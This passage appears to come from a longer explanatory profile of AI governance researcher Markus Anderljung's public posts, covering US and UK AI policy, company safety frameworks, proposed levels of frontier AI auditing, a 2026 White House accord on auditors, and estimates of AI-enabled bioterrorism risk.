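Anderljung's surviving posts on the US are much shorter, and three of them concern what a government can do without passing a new law. On 30 October 2023 he greeted the "long-awaited" White House executive order on AI by listing its eight subjects, from safety and privacy to workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. The order was vulnerable because a president can cancel a predecessor's orders, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation strengthens the case Anderljung and Korinek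 made a year earlier for Congress to act.

On 8 June 2024 he recommended a blog post by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, on what the end of Chevron deference would mean for AI. Under this doctrine, courts accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine on 28 June, so judges now decide for themselves what ambiguous laws mean, although Congress can still explicitly leave some decisions to an agency.

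The change matters for AI because agencies often have to rely on old laws. The 2023 order, for example, based its reporting duties for developers on the Defense Production Act of 1950. If a company challenged a similar rule today, judges would have less reason to defer to the government's reading of the law. The ruling also matters when Congress writes new laws. If it wants a regulator to adjust a compute threshold as training methods improve, it should state that power clearly.

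On 14 January 2026, Anderljung commented on a new rule for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. He wrote that it looked as if the chips would have to make a "stopover" in the US so that the government could charge a 25% import tariff. He appears to have been quoting another user, who noted that the rule required third-party testing in the US before export and called this a "neat trick". Chips shipped directly from Taiwan, where they are made, to China would not incur a US import tariff.

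Anderljung added that charging the 25% on the export "wouldn't have been legal". The US Constitution does forbid taxes on exports. Routing the chips through the US may not solve the problem, because an importer could argue in court that a tariff on chips that enter the country only to leave again is really an export tax. Testing could also have a purpose besides the tariff, such as confirming that a shipment contains only permitted chips. Anderljung explained how the rule seemed to work but did not say whether China should get the chips.

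LunarCrush's archive has no posts by him on the final AI Act negotiations of late 2023, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, or New York's RAISE Act.

### His case for a British law

On 17 July 2024 Anderljung quoted the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the British government's planned laws. The new Labour government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. The promise was cautious, and the speech did not name an AI bill.

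Two months later, just before Labour's annual conference, he used a thread and the first post on his new blog, "Frontier AI Regulation in the UK", to set out what such a law should do. He thought AI could help revive Britain's sluggish productivity growth. But he expected a few systems from a handful of companies to support "a huge swath" of economic activity, and those companies would know far more about the systems than their customers or the government would. He thought the resulting "structural risk" might justify intervention even if nobody used AI to build a weapon. For example, if thousands of businesses relied on one model, a single fault could disrupt them all at once.

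As in 2023, he argued against waiting to see AI's effects before making rules. He didn't think "we have that luxury", because a new generation of models would be on sale before Parliament had received a bill. The EU's experience supports him. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until more than five years later.

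But slow lawmaking is also a reason to limit the detail in a law. The EU's 10^25 threshold began to look dated within a year of the Act taking effect. The Code's drafters tried to deal with this by recommending a review about every two years, plus emergency updates in rare cases. A British law could likewise set broad duties and leave the details to a regulator.

Anderljung wanted the British rules to focus, "at least initially", on the most powerful systems measured by training compute, with other measures added over time. He cited the EU and the US as precedents. Four months later, Trump revoked the executive order that had set the US precedent.

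By the end of 2025 the British government had still not introduced a bill. It did have the AI Security Institute, which tests models. Anderljung praised the institute in November 2024 for getting "a lot done in its first year". In their July 2025 statement on the Code, he and his fellow drafters cited its recruitment as an example for the EU, crediting its high pay, fast hiring and trips to California to find staff. They also remarked that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Without such regulation, the institute cannot order a developer to fix a dangerous flaw it finds in a model.

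## His comments on company safety policies, audits and risk tests

In countries like Britain, where no law lets the government order a fix, safety depends on what companies promise and on whether anyone else can check. Anderljung wrote on 12 July 2023 that we "can't trust AI companies to judge the safety or risks" of their own systems. He wanted many outside auditors, regulators and red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), all with enough access to assess the models.

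His comments on particular companies are friendlier, usually welcoming what they have done and sometimes pointing to what is missing. When Google began watermarking text from its Gemini models in May 2024, he hoped other developers would follow. The method slightly shifts the probabilities of many words, which leaves a statistical pattern in a long enough text. He then warned that thorough paraphrasing would probably defeat the watermark.

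### What the companies promised

Five days after declaring his distrust, he welcomed the news that a trust would control three of Anthropic's five board seats, calling it a "great development". He explained that Anthropic would create "class T" shares with enough votes to fill those seats. The trust could not sell the shares or collect dividends on them, so it would gain nothing directly from higher profits. He was also glad to learn more about the company's governance, since such information had been "really lacking".

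The trust has used its power, appointing Jay Kreps to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. But Anthropic disclosed in September 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the company had a prospectus for a stock market listing by September 2026. A listing brings in owners with a financial stake in the company, which the trustees lack. The trust changes who makes decisions at Anthropic, but Anderljung's original worry remains, because those people still depend on the company's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

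The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, and Anderljung wrote that its opening day "felt like a turning point". A week later he named two "underappreciated" results. The British government had published a report on responsible practice, which he considered the most comprehensive and useful document of its kind, and it had asked leading companies about their safety policies. In the surviving posts, he raised no doubts about those policies. They let outsiders compare companies, but where they only described current practice, they did not commit a company to continuing it.

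At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and committed to specify at what point a model's risk would be intolerable, how they would know if they had reached it and how they would stay below it. "Really glad to see this," Anderljung wrote, noting that the signatories included Mistral AI, xAI and China's Zhipu. He also highlighted a statement in which governments promised to identify thresholds for severe risk themselves.

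In the surviving posts, he didn't mention the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, which is that each company sets its own threshold and can keep its promise by setting a lenient one. Most of the leading signatories later published safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice then set out a similar commitment in more detail for companies that sign it. Mistral and xAI accepted this commitment, but Meta, which had signed in Seoul, did not.

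On 13 September 2024, Anderljung reported that OpenAI had followed its safety framework and rated a new system "medium" for chemical and biological risk and for persuasion. He added that the company had committed not to release a model that it still rated "high" after adding safeguards.

OpenAI has since rewritten those rules. The April 2025 version dropped the "medium" level and stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category. It allowed the release of a model with "high" capabilities if OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The old rating also took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Under both versions, though, OpenAI judged its own safeguards, which Anderljung had said companies should not be trusted to do.

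On 17 September 2024 he wrote of OpenAI's new "independent" board committee on safety that the details of its independence "aren't really clear". His doubt was fair, since all the committee's members also sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI partly addressed it in October 2025, when a restructuring moved the committee to the non-profit foundation that controls the business. The committee had the power to halt a release, and its chair did not become a director of the business.

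### Grading the promises

Anderljung's main proposal for checking companies is external scrutiny, in which outside auditors, researchers or regulators examine a model or company. In November 2023, in one of his most widely read threads, he announced a paper on it, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists six requirements under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. The requirements depend on each other. For example, an expert with a large budget will learn little without access, and an auditor with full access may still miss a problem by only following the company's checklist.

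Companies publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can examine them without special access. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which Anderljung wrote with his GovAI colleagues Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, has seven criteria and 21 indicators. Graders mark a framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The criteria fall into three groups: whether the framework would keep risk down if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell.

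In a footnote, Anderljung and his colleagues suggest giving each group a weight and multiplying the results, to discourage low scores. Multiplication does this well, since marks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63 but have a product of only 0.08. But the weights don't affect the ranking, because doubling the weight on one group doubles every company's total. To affect it, they would have to be exponents.

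"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" calls for governments to do the grading eventually, with help from academics and civil society, so that companies don't "grade their own homework". In a reply on X in September 2024, Anderljung wrote that GovAI might grade companies once more frameworks were out, but that he would be keen for others to do it. Others may be better placed, since GovAI has advised some companies on their safety frameworks. In August 2025, after another user pointed out that models and frameworks change over time, he recommended that graders repeat the exercise periodically.

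### Four levels of audit

A good grade for a safety policy doesn't prove that the company follows it. "Frontier AI companies need audits," Anderljung wrote on 19 January 2026, announcing a paper he wrote with 47 others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims. Not all the co-authors endorsed every claim in the paper. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the practical problems but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

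The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Duration | Access | Feasibility in January 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off, plus a little internal information | Achievable, with early pilots done | Other systems, and anything the company conceals |
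| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Expected by early to mid-2026, given investment in confidentiality and standard methods | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
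| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In his summary on X, Anderljung called AAL-2 achievable, wrote that AAL-3 "requires R&D" and described AAL-4 as "still speculative". The dates for these upper levels depended on significant investment beginning soon.

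At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's tests, which can expose a company that reported only its best results. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers are using.

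Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole companies because a correct finding about one product can mislead. A company might have a well-protected chatbot and a riskier model that only its staff use. It might change a filter the week after the audit. Or it might secure its public service while leaving the model's weights easy to steal.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million a year. An AAL-2 audit would add about 1% to the cost of training a model with $100 million of computing, and access is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money.

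### The auditors due by 31 December

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). In December, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

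LunarCrush's archive of Anderljung's posts ends seven months before the accord, so it has no comment from him on the agreement. The companies have not committed to a minimum level of assurance on the scale he promoted, and the timetable suggests that audits will start at a low level. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December will have 31 days before its board committee is due to meet. That is enough time for a short AAL-1 assessment, but an AAL-2 assessment takes months.

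An AAL-1 audit would also be poorly suited to the kind of events that led to the accord. Duball reports that the latest push for safety followed the Hugging Face hack, which began in an internal OpenAI test. AAL-1 auditors focus on one system and learn little about what else a company runs internally.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep the worst risks outside the scope, and still claim a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements might benefit her. Another auditor argues similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

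Brundage and colleagues anticipated much of this. They propose accrediting auditors, making them disclose financial ties and imposing waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as one already does for the auditors of American companies' accounts. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The accord doesn't settle any of these points.

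President Trump raised a more basic doubt when he announced the accord, telling reporters that it was very hard for anyone to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Outside evaluators have already completed AAL-1 assessments, so complexity doesn't rule out audits, though it is a reason to give auditors more time and access. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements, and an AI company could similarly have auditors work on its premises.

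Even a thorough auditor cannot stop a release. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Anderljung's position is closer to Pascal's than to the accord. He listed government regulators alongside auditors in his 2023 post, and the Code he helped write requires signatories to seek independent evaluators and report to the EU's AI Office.

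### What a test result means

Even if an auditor confirms that a model matches experts on a biology test, nobody yet knows how much more likely a disaster has become. Anderljung has been making this point since at least April 2024, when he said it was "hard to say" what model tests show about behaviour in the real world.

Anderljung shared a proposal by Alan Chan, published on GovAI's blog, to assess how well people can predict what a model will do. For example, a developer might give a 5% chance that users will defeat a new safeguard within a month, while an outside evaluator gives 60%. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If users defeat the safeguard within the month, the developer gets 0.90 and the evaluator 0.16. One result could be luck, but after a hundred such forecasts, a regulator would have a good idea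 of whose understanding of the model to trust.

This works only for things that happen fairly often. For rare disasters, Anderljung turned to a report he had helped edit, posting a thread about it on 16 December 2025. Luca Righetti, who wrote the report, leads work on national security risks at GovAI, according to GovAI's *Luca Righetti*.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) examined one narrow scenario, in which an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. He broke it into six factors, from how many people have the necessary skills to how many would die if an attack succeeded, and estimated them from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) then reviewed the work and gave their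 own estimates.

The future AI in his main scenario would give an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates the laboratory skills for such an attack and would also help with planning. The figures assume no further safeguards, and the brackets show 90% ranges:

| Estimate | Righetti | Reviewers' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of such an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
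| Annual chance with the future AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year with the future AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

"Expected deaths" are an average over possible outcomes. At a 1% annual chance, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, and an epidemic in the remaining year could kill millions.

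Anderljung gave the increase in his thread. In Righetti's report, it is 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. The archive is missing the number of deaths and any post explaining the conditions attached to it, so a reader of the surviving posts could mistake a forecast about future AI for an estimate of the harm from current models.

He also wrote that the reviewers' medians were "similar". They are, given that even the narrowest range in the table spans a factor of 33, but the difference could affect a decision. Righetti notes that his scenario would meet OpenAI's $100 billion definition of "severe harm". The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or roughly $50 billion at the same value per death, which would not meet that definition.

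Critics have long questioned whether anyone should quantify the risk of terrorism. Attacks are rare, so estimates rest heavily on judgement, and Righetti acknowledges that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions. Some researchers also regard the discussion of AI and bioterrorism as speculative. Agreement among the eleven reviewers is only limited reassurance, because they started from the same six-factor model and may share its mistakes.

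Righetti replies that companies and governments have to decide about safeguards anyway, and that a simple model shows which assumptions they disagree on. He published a calculator so that readers can enter their own assumptions. He also co-wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters that found a similar increase. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities. The survey covered a broader set of causes, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

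Anderljung called Righetti's approach a "template" for interpreting tests of dangerous capabilities. He attributed the wide ranges in the estimates to both genuine disagreement among experts and the limits of modelling, and concluded that "now is a time for empirics". The estimates are most useful for deciding what to study next. Because the ranges are so wide, a company that used the central figure as a pass mark could approve or block a model almost by chance.

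### Threats that the tests neglect

In February 2026 Anderljung recommended a TIME article by Rebecca Hersman, a new colleague at GovAI, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to his summary, companies that test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks mostly imagine the attacker as a lone terrorist with a virus, but other weapons require different skills and so need their own tests and safeguards.

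Hersman and Nelson blamed the division of knowledge between AI companies and governments. Companies lack the classified intelligence to judge threats from states and organised terrorist groups, while governments lack the companies' data and understanding of their models. Private auditors would not fill that gap unless they had security clearances. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to need clearances at AAL-4.

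Anderljung added that if he had to choose a single threat in this area, he would still focus on pandemics, but "we should be able to deal with multiple risks not just one". Righetti had likewise warned that his own scenario was only one path to harm. Anderljung thought the neglected kinds of attack deserved attention partly because they are much more common, so analysts can correct their assumptions using real cases before anyone attempts the rarer and deadlier kind.
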